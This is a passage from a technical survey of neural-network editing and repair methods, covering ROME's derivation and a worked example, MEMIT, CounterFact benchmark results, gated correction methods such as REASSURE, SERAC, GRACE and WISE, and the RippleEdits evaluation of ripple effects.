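An edit like this could reduce accuracy on classes for which snow is useful evidence, such as "ski". Santurkar and colleagues therefore checked the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow. Accuracy on them fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images, so the edit may have caused more than three new errors while correcting others. A loss of three would be too small to notice across all 50,000 test images, which is a good reason to test the images most likely to be affected. But the 246 images are spread over many classes, so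 this test can't rule out serious harm to one of them.

They also repaired a weakness of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A piece of paper with "iPod" written on it was enough to make CLIP classify a teapot or a mug as an iPod. Mapping the written word to a blank patch, again with one example, corrected all the errors in their test. Fine-tuning the later layers could also correct many of them, but it needed more careful settings and did other damage, such as sometimes making the model associate the word "iPod" with the class of the training example.

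This side effect suggests why fine-tuning struggled with snow. An example labelled "police van" trains the network to answer "police van" when it sees a snowy road, which doesn't help it recognize a fire truck on one. A larger experiment fits this explanation. Santurkar and colleagues used image-processing models to find objects such as wheels and roads in photographs and give them new textures, such as wood, graffiti or snow. They edited classifiers using examples from one class and tested them on others. With only three examples, editing often corrected more than 20% of the errors that the new texture had caused in other classes. Fine-tuning worked on the training class, but usually caused more errors than it fixed in the others.

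The edits used few images, but choosing the layer and step size took many more. Santurkar and colleagues set aside 30% of the altered images for this, including images from other classes. Fine-tuning had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair. But someone with only one example would have to guess the settings or borrow them from another task, as Santurkar and colleagues did for the snowy roads.

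### Deriving ROME's update

ROME applies the same idea to W₂, the second matrix of an MLP in a language model. The output of W₂ is added to the vector h with no non-linear step in between, so a formula can give the whole update.

Let W be the existing matrix, Δ the change, k\* the key for the subject of the fact and v\* the value that should come out. The new matrix must satisfy (W + Δ)k\* = v\*, which means

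Δk\* = r, where r = v\* − Wk\*

Many changes satisfy this equation. Meng and colleagues choose the one that minimises the squared error on the old pairs, ‖(W + Δ)K − V‖². They assume that the trained W already minimises this error. If so, adding Δ raises the error by exactly ‖ΔK‖², the total squared change in the layer's outputs for the old keys. The assumption is only a convenience, because W was not trained to minimise this error, but changing the old outputs as little as possible is a sensible aim even without it.

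We can solve for each row of Δ separately. Write row i as a column vector d. It must satisfy d · k\* = rᵢ, and it contributes dᵀCd to the total disturbance, where C = KKᵀ. At the minimum, the gradient of dᵀCd, which is 2Cd, must be proportional to the gradient of the constraint, which is k\*. So d is a multiple of C⁻¹k\*, and the constraint determines which multiple:

d = rᵢ C⁻¹k\* / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

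Putting the rows together gives ROME's update:

Δ = r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Each row is already the best possible, so giving some of the layer's outputs more weight than others would not change the result. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves this for several new keys at once.

For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

Δk = r × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction is 1 for k\* itself and should be close to 0 for the key of an unrelated subject. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) explains C⁻¹ as a rescaling of the space of keys. Two subjects may have similar keys only because they share features that almost every key has. After rescaling, these common features count for less, and the keys of unrelated subjects are nearly perpendicular.

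Nobody has a list of the keys that W learned during training, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. The overall scale of C cancels out in the formula, so a sample is enough if it is representative. Wikipedia may not be representative, since Kwon and colleagues found that it leaves directions used for mathematics and code unprotected. They made 20,000 edits to Qwen3-8B with AlphaEdit, a later editor that also uses C. The edited model solved 10.9% of a set of school mathematics problems when C came from Wikipedia, and 79.9% when it came from text the model had generated itself.

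### An update worked by hand

Suppose the layer has two inputs and two outputs, W is the identity matrix, and

C = [[4, 1·0], [0, 1]] = diag(4, 1)

so old keys use the first direction more than the second. We want the key (1, 1), which currently returns (1, 1), to return (1, 2). The calculation takes three steps:

1. The missing part of the value is r = (1, 2) − (1, 1) = (0, 1).
2. The direction is C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), and its dot product with k\* is 1.25.
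3. The first row of Δ is zero, and the second is (0.25, 1) / 1.25 = (0.2, 0.8).

The new matrix is

W′ = [[1, 0], [0.2, 1.8]]

The edited matrix returns (1, 2) for the key (1, 1), as required. The output for the common key (1, 0) shifts by 0.2, from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2). If we had used the identity matrix in place of C, the second row of Δ would have been (0.5, 0.5), and the output for the common key would have shifted by 0.5. The output for the rarer key (0, 1) shifts more under ROME, by 0.8 instead of 0.5. ROME limits the average disturbance by allowing larger changes to the outputs for rare inputs.

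### Choosing the key and the value

The formula requires k\* and v\*. To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, Meng and colleagues run the model on short texts that end with "Space Needle" and begin with different random words. They record the vector that enters W₂ in layer 18 at the last token of the name, and average it over the texts to get k\*. The random beginnings make the edit less dependent on what comes before the name. Without them, ROME's overall score on their main benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

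They find v\* by gradient descent, without changing any weights. They replace the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector z, run the rest of the model, and adjust z to minimise the sum of two terms:

- the average of −log P("Paris") on prompts such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of"
- the KL divergence between the altered and original models' predictions after "Space Needle is a"

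The KL term should keep the model treating the Space Needle as a tower. It is needed because the key represents only the subject. A token in GPT-2 receives no information from later tokens, so the vector at "Needle" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city or its height. The edit changes the layer's output in both cases, so v\* has to supply the new city without altering what else the model associates with the tower.

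It does not always succeed. After GPT-2 XL was edited to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, it generated a sample in which Microsoft had used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

An edit carries over to a paraphrase only if the paraphrase produces a key close to k\*. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that ROME succeeds much less often on rephrased prompts when the edit is made in a higher layer, and suggests that the keys for the original and rephrased prompts become less similar there.

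### Two kinds of least change

Sotoudeh and Thakur's provable repair also looks for the smallest change to a single layer that satisfies a constraint. It measures the change by how much the weights differ, whereas ROME measures it by how much the layer's outputs on old keys differ.

In the worked example, minimising the largest change to any weight (the ℓ∞ norm) changes the second row by (0.5, 0.5), just as ignoring C does. If we instead minimise the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ₁ norm), then (1, 0), (0, 1) and every split between them are equally good, so a solver could return a change that shifts the output for the common key by 1 or one that doesn't shift it at all. Neither norm depends on which inputs are common. ROME's update has a larger sum of squared weight changes than the update that ignores C (0.68 against 0.5), but it disturbs the old outputs less in total (0.8 against 1.25).

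ROME therefore partly answers De Cao and colleagues' objection to limits on weight changes. It limits the average change in one layer's output, but later layers could still turn a small change there into a different answer. Sotoudeh and Thakur's definition of a minimal repair allows any user-chosen measure of size, so in principle it could include ROME's. But ROME's measure is quadratic, so the problem would no longer be a linear program.

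The constraints also differ. Provable repair constrains the network's final output, whereas ROME constrains the output of one layer in the middle of the model. ROME guarantees only that this layer returns v\* for the exact key k\*. A real prompt produces a slightly different key, and nothing guarantees that v\* will lead to the right word.

In return, ROME takes far less computation than the linear program, which has one unknown for every weight in the layer, or tens of millions for an MLP matrix in GPT-J. ROME needs a short search for v\* and the inverse of C, which it can reuse for every edit to that layer. An edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

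### Testing ROME on false facts

Earlier tests of fact editing used zsRE, a collection of questions with paraphrases. Meng and colleagues found it too easy for two reasons. In benchmarks of this kind, the edit's target answer is often one the model was already likely to give. zsRE also tests for damage by checking a randomly chosen fact, which an edit is unlikely to disturb. On GPT-2 XL, accuracy on these unrelated facts was 24.2% before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% afterward, whichever editor they used.

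They therefore built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements. One record changes the position of Percy Snow, an American football player, from linebacker to goaltender. Besides the statement to be edited, a record contains:

- two paraphrases, some of which follow an irrelevant sentence
- neighbourhood prompts about other subjects for which the original answer is correct, such as other linebackers
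- openings such as "Percy Snow is incredible at", from which the model continues writing

The neighbours are a hard test because their keys are likely to resemble the edited one. An edit succeeds on the statement or a paraphrase if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. It succeeds on a neighbour if the old answer remains more probable. The table gives the success rates for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records.

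| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning, ℓ∞ limit | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well on both paraphrases and neighbours. The unedited model got 78.1% of the neighbours right, so ROME lost less than three points. Fine-tuning changed the answers to most paraphrases but also to many neighbours. Limiting the weight changes spared more neighbours but missed more paraphrases. Training MEND on CounterFact made it much better on paraphrases and much worse on neighbours. For example, after an edit changing Percy Snow's position to goaltender, the model would rate "goaltender" as more likely than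 "linebacker" for almost any linebacker.

Both fine-tuning methods also changed a single MLP matrix, in a layer Meng and colleagues chose after trying several. So ROME's advantage can't come simply from editing one layer, which agrees with what Bau and colleagues found for domes. On GPT-J, ROME again did best overall, with 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on neighbours. But on zsRE, a version of MEND trained on that benchmark beat ROME on paraphrases, with 99.3% right.

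CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts suit ROME because they are about different subjects, which ROME's key separates. They do not test whether other facts about the *same* subject survive. Those facts are the most likely to be harmed, because the edit changes the layer's output for every question about that subject. The continuations give some indication of whether this happens. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning, for 50 facts. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text the more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

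ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's completion of "The Space Needle is in" does not change its completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so the reverse statement needs its own edit.

### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert thousands together. It replaces ROME's exact constraint with a compromise between old and new pairs, minimising

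Σ_old ‖W′kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ_new ‖W′kᵢ − vᵢ‖²

With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the missing parts of their values as the columns of R, the solution is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of Wikipedia text, multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ gives the old pairs more weight, so the edited model keeps more of its previous behaviour but learns the new facts less well. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues set λ to 15,000.

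*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, except that ROME enforces the new fact exactly. In the worked example, with C₀ = diag(4, 1), MEMIT's formula changes the second row by (0.11, 0.44), which is 5/9 of ROME's change. The edited key returns (1, 1.56) instead of (1, 2), and the output for the common key shifts by 0.11 instead of 0.2. Kwon and colleagues' general formula can also handle a batch, and it gives an exact solution for many keys if none of them is a combination of the others. But if two subjects have nearly the same key and need very different values, an exact solution may require a very large change to the weights, whereas MEMIT can accept some error on both.

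MEMIT also divides the work among several layers. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, and the algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. For each fact, it finds by gradient descent a vector z that produces the new answer if it replaces the hidden state at layer 8, at the last token of the subject.
2. It runs the model, collects the keys at layer 3 and calculates how far the hidden state at layer 8 is from z.
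3. It updates layer 3 with the formula above, aiming to supply one sixth of that difference.
4. It runs the altered model again, because the edit to layer 3 has changed the inputs of later layers, and updates layer 4 to supply one fifth of what remains.
5. It continues upwards in the same way until layer 8, which aims to supply everything still missing.

Suppose the hidden state has to move by 6 units. The target for layer 3 is 1. If its update achieves only 0.5, then 5.5 remain, and the target for layer 4 is 1.1. Later layers can make up for a shortfall in earlier ones, but no later edit can correct a shortfall at layer 8.

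Meng and colleagues spread the change across several layers because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. In their tests, editing more layers improved success on the edited facts, paraphrases and neighbours. Editing late MLP layers or attention worked considerably worse, which they take as support for choosing layers by causal tracing. Edits to late layers may also work worse because they come after attention has carried information about the subject to the end of the prompt.

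For a handful of facts, ROME still handled paraphrases better than MEMIT, though it preserved neighbouring facts slightly less well. Meng and colleagues attribute this to ROME's exact constraint. ROME's performance began to decline at 32 edits, whereas MEMIT could insert 10,000 facts in one batch. Meng and colleagues also tested MEMIT on true facts by inserting the winners of the November 2022 United States congressional and governors' races into GPT-J. The edits succeeded on every edited statement and on 94% of paraphrases. In another test, the researchers inserted the constellations of 289 stars, and the model's accuracy on them rose from 53% to 86%.

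### Who cited whom

The route from image models to ROME is well documented in the papers' citations. Bau and colleagues cite Kohonen and Anderson. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues cite the same two and also Bau and colleagues, whom they credit with the constrained update. David Bau co-wrote both papers.

Santurkar and colleagues explicitly built on the GAN method to edit classifiers, but ROME did not develop from their work. Their paper, with Bau as a co-author, appeared two months before ROME's, yet the ROME paper does not cite it. Santurkar and colleagues do cite MEND, KnowledgeEditor and the work on knowledge neurons as concurrent research on language models.

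None of these papers cites software engineers' work on DNN repair, such as Arachne or provable repair. The ROME paper cites MEND and KnowledgeEditor. The MEMIT paper adds Editable Neural Networks and still cites Kohonen and Anderson, but it omits Bau and colleagues' GAN paper and the paper by Santurkar and colleagues. A missing citation doesn't prove that the authors hadn't read a paper. But the work on image generators is a complete source for ROME's mathematics, so the mathematics can be explained without provable repair, which had posed its own least-change problem for a single layer ten months earlier.

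## Corrections stored outside the original weights

The methods described so far change weights that the network also uses for other inputs. The alternative is to leave the original network f as it is and add a component q that answers only certain inputs. A test, or gate, decides which ones:

f′(x) = q(x) if the gate accepts x, and f(x) otherwise

Any input that the gate rejects gets exactly the original answer. Locality therefore fails only when the gate accepts an unrelated input. Generality fails when the gate rejects a related input or when q gives the wrong answer for one. Most of the difficulty is now in deciding which inputs a correction covers rather than in computing a weight change.

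### Lookup tables and caches

Sinitsin and colleagues rejected lookup tables because they correct only the exact inputs stored in them. They did test a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares the internal vectors of a new image with those of stored images and predicts from the labels of the closest ones. To correct a mistake, the editor flips the labels of stored neighbours until the prediction changes. On CIFAR-10, with ten neighbours, the drawdown was 1.76 points, close to the 1.77 points from editing an ordinary network with RMSProp. With 100 neighbours it fell to 1.05, but the classifier made more mistakes before any edits. Leaving the weights unchanged evidently doesn't protect other predictions by itself, since the images with flipped labels are also neighbours of other images.

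In an appendix to the MEND paper, Mitchell and colleagues tried a cache for language models. For each edit it stores the wanted answer and a vector zₑ, the average of the model's final-layer vectors over the prompt. When a new input produces the average vector z, the cache returns the stored answer if

‖z − zₑ‖ < ε

They set the radius ε so that the cache did about as much damage as MEND, then tried half and twice that radius. The table gives drawdown in percentage points of accuracy.

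| Radius | Fact-checking: success | Fact-checking: drawdown | Questions: success | Questions: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε/2 | 70% | under 0.1 | 70% | under 0.1 |
| ε | 96% | under 0.1 | over 99% | 0.2 |
| 2ε | over 99% | 25.0 | 100% | 22.0 |

At the tuned radius, the cache roughly matched MEND, which scored over 99% on fact-checking and 98% on questions. But the best radius was 6.5 for one task and 3 for the other, and doubling it sharply reduced performance. Halving it reduced success only on related inputs, because the edited input is at distance zero and the cache always accepts it. On continuing Wikipedia passages, the cache succeeded on 0.1% of edits and MEND on 86%. These passages are about ten times as long as the inputs in the other two tasks and full of other details, so an average vector is a poor guide to whether two of them call for the same edit.

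### Predicting where a classifier will fail

Researchers working on classifiers had already tried training the gate. Kauschke and Fürnkranz's *Batchwise Patching of Classifiers* treated an existing classifier as a black box and trained one model to recognise the inputs it gets wrong and another to answer them. *Patching Deep Neural Networks for Nonstationary Environments*, by Kauschke, Lehmann and Fürnkranz (2019), adapted this to neural networks. Its patch network takes the original network's internal vectors as input, so it can reuse features the original has learned. They wanted to keep a classifier useful as its data changed, so both added models learn from batches of newly labelled data rather than from individual mistakes.

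An earlier paper, *Towards Neural Network Patching* (Kauschke and Lehmann, 2018), shows how much the results depend on the gate. In one series of tests, the original classifier had learned only some of the ten digits before the others began to appear. The table gives average accuracy after that point.

| Digits already learned | Original alone | Patch answers everything | Patch with error predictor |
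|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 22.5% | 81.8% | 81.2% |
| 0 to 4 | 50.8% | 92.9% | 92.1% |
| 0 to 6 | 70.2% | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| 0 to 8 | 88.8% | 94.6% | 96.7% |

The error predictor helped only when the original model was still right on most inputs. When the original's accuracy fell below about 65%, the predictor made so many mistakes that it was better to send every input to the patch. Kauschke and Lehmann had expected the patch to do best when trained only on inputs the original got wrong, since that is a smaller problem. This was never the best choice, because the predictor also sent the patch inputs that the original got right, and the patch had not been trained on those.

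The gate can also forget when to use the original network. In another test, the digits were upside down for 20,000 images and then returned to normal. The unchanged original network could still read normal digits, but the predictor had trained on upside-down ones for so long that it no longer sent normal digits to it. The system lost as much of its old ability as a network whose weights had changed. Mixing stored examples of normal digits into the predictor's training solved the problem but slightly slowed adaptation to the upside-down ones.

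### A patch for one linear region

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, built a gate that needs no training. Their method, REASSURE, uses the linear regions of a ReLU network, within each of which the output is a linear function of the input. It builds a patch in four steps:

1. It finds the linear region A that contains the faulty input, and describes A by a list of linear inequalities.
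2. By linear programming, it finds a function p(x) = cx + d such that f(x) + p(x) is acceptable everywhere in A and the largest value of |p(x)| in A is as small as possible.
3. It builds a small support network g(x) that equals 1 in A and falls to 0 just outside. A number γ sets how steeply it falls.
4. It combines the two into a patch and adds this to the original network:

h(x) = σ( p(x) + K g(x) − K ) − σ( −p(x) + K g(x) − K )

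Here σ is the ReLU and K is at least as large as |p(x)| for every valid input. In A, g is 1, so the K terms cancel and the formula reduces to σ(p) − σ(−p), which is p. Where g is 0, both σ terms are zero, so the patch is zero.

The tiny network from the account of provable repair outputs −x between 0 and 1 and stays at −1 beyond 1. If the output must lie between −0.8 and 0 for every x from 0 to 1, the largest violation is 0.2, at x = 1, and p(x) = 0.2x corrects it. If inputs run from −1 to 3, we can set K = 0.6, and we choose γ = 10. The output is now −0.8 at x = 1, slopes back to −1 by about x = 1.03, and is unchanged from there on. It doesn't jump, though it can in a decoupled network. However, the repair also moves the output at x = 0.5 from −0.5 to −0.4, although −0.5 was already acceptable.

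Fu and Li prove the following for ReLU networks:

- **Soundness:** the repaired network meets the specification on the faulty input and throughout its linear region.
- **Completeness:** the method always finds a patch.
- **Limited side effects:** if γ is large enough, outputs stay exactly the same in every region that does not touch A. Outputs in a neighbouring region may change, but if that region met the specification before, it still does. A new patch therefore can't undo an earlier one.
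- **Minimality:** if γ is large enough, no other ReLU network that meets the specification and is linear on A has a smaller maximum difference from the original output.
- **Efficiency:** the running time is polynomial in the size of the network and the number of faulty regions.

Fu and Li's method requires the permitted outputs to form a convex set, as they do when the requirement is that a given label scores highest. The user does not have to choose a layer but must choose γ, and Fu and Li leave open how large it must be. Their method minimises the change to the outputs, whereas the methods of Goldberger and colleagues and of Sotoudeh and Thakur minimise the change to the weights.

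In the watermark test that Goldberger and colleagues devised, REASSURE changed the labels of all 100 watermarks and left accuracy on ordinary digits at 96.8%. The minimal weight change reduced that accuracy to 87.5% after one watermark and 5.1% after 100.

On images, REASSURE is guaranteed to fix the inputs it is given, but it corrects few if any others. Fu and Li repaired 100 of the test images that a digit classifier got wrong, and its test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. The test set has 10,000 images, so the 100 repaired images account for the whole gain. (Provable repair of the first hidden layer lowered accuracy to 96.1%.) The classifier has 784 inputs, and its 512 hidden neurons divide the input space into an enormous number of regions, so two pictures of the same digit are very unlikely to fall in the same region and share a patch.

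Regions are more useful when the network has few inputs. Fu and Li tested a three-input aircraft-advisory network that violated a safety rule in 87 regions. REASSURE repaired all 87 in 2.5 seconds and lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%. Provable repair also corrected them all but lowered accuracy to 85.6%.

Each region needs its own patch, which added an average of 66 weights to the aircraft network. For a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million weights, a patch that started from the pixels would have needed roughly 500 million. Fu and Li instead started the patch near the end of the network, where it needed 500,000. The locality guarantee then applies only to the vectors entering the layer where the patch starts, not to images. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3% after 50 repairs.

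*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) found that REASSURE satisfied the constraints in the repaired regions, but that the network performed significantly worse there. The small example has the same weakness at x = 0.5, because one linear correction applies to a whole region, including inputs that needed no correction. The paper also reports that REASSURE can't handle conditional constraints.

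### Learning which questions an edit covers

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) moved the gate outside the language model. Its method, SERAC, stores each edit as text, such as "What type of submarine was USS Lawrence (DD-8) classified as? Gearing-class destroyer". A small language model, the scope classifier, compares each new question with every stored edit and estimates the probability that the edit applies. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second small model, the counterfactual model, reads that edit with the question and produces the answer. Otherwise, the original model answers.

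Both small models learn from practice edits, each with examples of questions it should and should not affect. In the destroyer example, the edit should change the answer to "True or false: was USS Lawrence Paulding-class?" but not the answer to a question about USS Sumner. The two models train separately and never use the original model's weights, so the same pair worked on T5 models of several sizes without retraining.

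The table compares methods on a T5 model with 770 million weights after ten simultaneous edits. "Changed" is the share of answers to unrelated questions that differ from the original model's. The hard questions include true-or-false questions and close neighbours, such as the questions about the two ships.

| Method | Ordinary: success | Ordinary: changed | Hard: success | Hard: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
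| SERAC | 98.6% | 0.9% | 91.3% | 2.8% |
| Cache with a radius | 94.4% | 5.1% | 51.5% | 13.2% |
| MEND | 82.3% | 18.7% | 47.8% | 25.5% |
| SERAC's gate, original model answers | 48.7% | 3.0% | 27.8% | 2.7% |

The cache beat MEND on both kinds of question, so even a simple gate was a strong competitor once there were several edits. In the last row, the original model received the stored edit in its prompt but mostly failed to use it, so a good gate isn't enough on its own. That T5 model had been trained only to answer questions from memory, and a current model would probably follow the prompt better.

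Most of SERAC's remaining errors came from its scope classifier. On hard related questions, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time and the counterfactual model 98.7%. When the classifier wrongly accepted a question that was close to an edit but unaffected by it, the answer was almost always wrong, because the counterfactual model answered only 4.2% of such questions correctly. Fact-checking was harder for the classifier, which correctly rejected only 70.6% of claims that were close to an edit but unaffected by it.

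Mitchell and colleagues compared two designs for the classifier. One turns each text into a vector and measures the distance between vectors, which takes less computation. The other reads the edit and the new input together. On fact-checking, the second design cut the share of changed answers from 24.7% to 7.4% with the same underlying model. Many of the claims differ only in a number, such as 105,000 deaths instead of 111,000, and two such sentences produce nearly the same vector.

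SERAC adds little delay with the faster gate, but its memory grows by about 3 kilobytes with each edit. It also needs practice edits that show where the boundary should lie. If real edits differ in kind from the practice ones, the gate may put the boundary in the wrong place.

### Gates inside a language model

Later methods put the gate back inside the language model, where it tests the vectors that the model computes anyway. Transformer-Patcher, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds one neuron to the last MLP for each mistake, or one for each wrong token when the model generates text. In the formula for an MLP, W₁ gains a row k and W₂ gains a column v, so for a vector h the layer adds

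v σ(k · h + b)

With a ReLU, this is zero unless k · h + b is positive. Training sets k and b so that the neuron activates on the input that caused the mistake but not on a stored sample of other inputs, and sets v so that the model's answer is correct. Huang and colleagues reported correcting up to thousands of errors in succession. The neuron activates for every vector on one side of a flat boundary, at any distance from it, so locality depends on how well the stored sample represents future inputs.

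GRACE, which Hartvigsen and colleagues published in the same year, stores the vector that an input the model got wrong produces at a chosen layer, along with a radius and a replacement vector learned to give the right answer. If a new input's vector falls within that radius of the stored vector, GRACE uses the replacement as the layer's output. When a new edit lands close to an old one with the same answer, GRACE enlarges the radius. If the answers differ, it shrinks the radii so that the two regions don't overlap. GRACE resembles the cache in the MEND appendix, except that each edit has its own radius.

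WISE (2024) stores edits in a copy W₂′ of an MLP's second matrix. For the vector a = σ(W₁h) that enters this matrix, the gate computes

score = ‖(W₂′ − W₂) a‖

and uses the copy if the score exceeds a threshold. The score is the size of the difference that the edits would make to the layer's output. ROME limits the same quantity on old keys to protect them. WISE trains the copy so that the score is high for edited inputs and low for unrelated ones, then uses it to tell them apart.

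In *REPAIR*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend this design to several copies and use the one with the highest score. Their system regularly checks whether stored edits still work, deletes the copy with the highest error rate, and trains a new one on the edits that failed. It also groups similar edits for training. They compared the methods on the zsRE questions with an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Each cell gives reliability, generality and locality in per cent.

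| Method | After 1 edit | After 30 edits | After 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 97 / 36 / 100 | 96 / 17 / 100 | 93 / 8 / 100 |
| WISE | 94 / 92 / 100 | 62 / 60 / 86 | 45 / 44 / 51 |
| REPAIR | 94 / 92 / 100 | 93 / 90 / 87 | 68 / 65 / 89 |
| MEMIT | 84 / 81 / 99 | 73 / 72 / 95 | 63 / 63 / 62 |

These figures come from the developers of REPAIR, who had less reason to tune GRACE and WISE well than their own method. The contrast between GRACE and WISE is still informative. GRACE almost never changes an unrelated answer, but it fails on most paraphrases of the edited question, even after a single edit. WISE handles paraphrases nearly as well as the edited questions themselves, but after 1,000 edits it changes about half of the unrelated answers. After the same number of edits, MEMIT, which has no gate and writes directly into the weights, does better than WISE on all three measures.

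Wang and colleagues attribute WISE's decline to the gate, whose scores for edited, reworded and unrelated questions overlap more as edits accumulate. REPAIR separates these scores better but not fully. On a Qwen model, its locality after 1,000 edits was 67%, below WISE's 72%. After 100 edits with REPAIR, a model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell from 65.9% to 63.3%. Few exam questions are likely to concern the edited facts, so a gate that rejected unrelated inputs would have left the score almost unchanged. In one test, grouping similar edits raised locality from 29.4% to 42.5% but cut the success rate on the edited questions from 43.5% to 23.1%.

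### Where each gate draws the boundary

The network's own structure sets the boundary of the region where REASSURE applies a correction. This makes the guarantee possible, but it also prevents anyone from widening the region to include more related inputs. The method can't transfer directly to a language model, because attention multiplies vectors that all depend on the input, so a transformer has no linear regions of this kind.

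Widening a radius helps only if related inputs are closer than unrelated ones, and in language they often aren't. "Who is the UK PM?" shares few words with the longer question about the prime minister, while the same question about France differs from it by a single word. If the model's vectors reflect wording more than meaning, any radius wide enough to include the paraphrase also includes the question about France. GRACE's results suggest that it more often misses paraphrases than accepts unrelated inputs.

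A learned classifier can draw a boundary of any shape, and SERAC's classifier takes the edit itself as input instead of relying on a distance. This explains its advantage on hard questions, but there is no proof that it will classify unseen inputs correctly. The error predictor of Kauschke and colleagues has a harder task because it must predict whether the original network will be wrong, while SERAC's classifier only has to determine whether a question concerns a particular stored correction.

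### Parallel inventions

Sinitsin and colleagues rejected lookup tables. The MEND paper cites their work and tests a cache with a radius. The SERAC paper, which has the same five authors as the MEND paper, uses that cache as a baseline. REPAIR cites SERAC, GRACE and WISE.

This line of work doesn't cite the classifier patches. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Sotoudeh and Thakur as an example of constrained fine-tuning, but their discussion of related work mentions neither Kauschke's patch networks nor REASSURE. Despite its name, REPAIR cites no work on classifier repair. SERAC's division into a gate and a second answering model therefore looks like a rediscovery of a design that Kauschke and colleagues published three years earlier.

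Classifier researchers also overlooked the work by Kauschke and colleagues. Fu and Li cite Editable Neural Networks, MODE and provable repair, and describe the decoupled network as the only earlier repair method they know of that extends a network's architecture. Kauschke and colleagues had added a patch network to a classifier two years earlier.

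## Whether a correction extends to related inputs

A test of generality needs a list of related inputs and the right answer to each. Sotoudeh and Thakur call an input related if it lies outside the repair specification but resembles the inputs in it. They give no general measure of resemblance, and each of their three experiments handled it differently:

- **Foggy digits:** the fog makes inputs related. The same 10,000 test digits appear twice, as related inputs with fog and as unrelated inputs without it.
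- **Aircraft advisories:** a safety rule makes inputs related. Any other situation in which the network breaks the same rule should also benefit from the repair.
- **Difficult photographs:** the images share no feature, so generality went untested.

Papers on language models usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, city, Seattle). An edit replaces o with a new object o\*. A paraphrased question has the same subject and relation, so its correct answer is also o\*. Editing methods can do well on these questions, as ROME did on CounterFact. It is harder to update other triples whose objects must change as a result of the edit.

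### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these consequences ripple effects. In their main example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, then asks six kinds of question:

- **Logical generalisation:** siblinghood works in both directions, so Carminowe's sibling should now be Prince.
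- **Compositionality I:** the question continues from the new object, for example by asking for the profession of Prince's sibling.
- **Compositionality II:** the question leads to the subject without naming it, as in "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records".
- **Subject aliasing:** Prince Roger Nelson should have the same new sibling.
- **Preservation:** Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling.
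- **Relation specificity:** Prince's mother should be the same as before.

The benchmark has 4,000 edits based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, with about 19 to 27 questions per edit. Half the edits add recent facts, and the other half replace the object of a true fact with a false one of the same type. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model had known the original answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that GPT-2 XL answered correctly.

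| Kind of question | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Compositionality I | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Compositionality II | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Relation specificity | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The last row is the most worrying because its questions require no inference. The model had answered them correctly before the edit and got more than 60% wrong afterwards. CounterFact doesn't detect this damage because its neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects. But aliases caused little trouble, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting.

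ROME stores a fact in only one direction, a limitation that Meng and colleagues acknowledge and that is consistent with its low score on logical generalisation. An edit attached to the name "Prince" has no direct effect on a question that names only Carminowe. ROME scored almost the same on both kinds of composition, although by the same reasoning it should do worse on the second, where the question doesn't name the edited subject. Perhaps the model's internal vector for "the founder of Paisley Park Records" is similar enough to its vector for "Prince" to trigger the edit.

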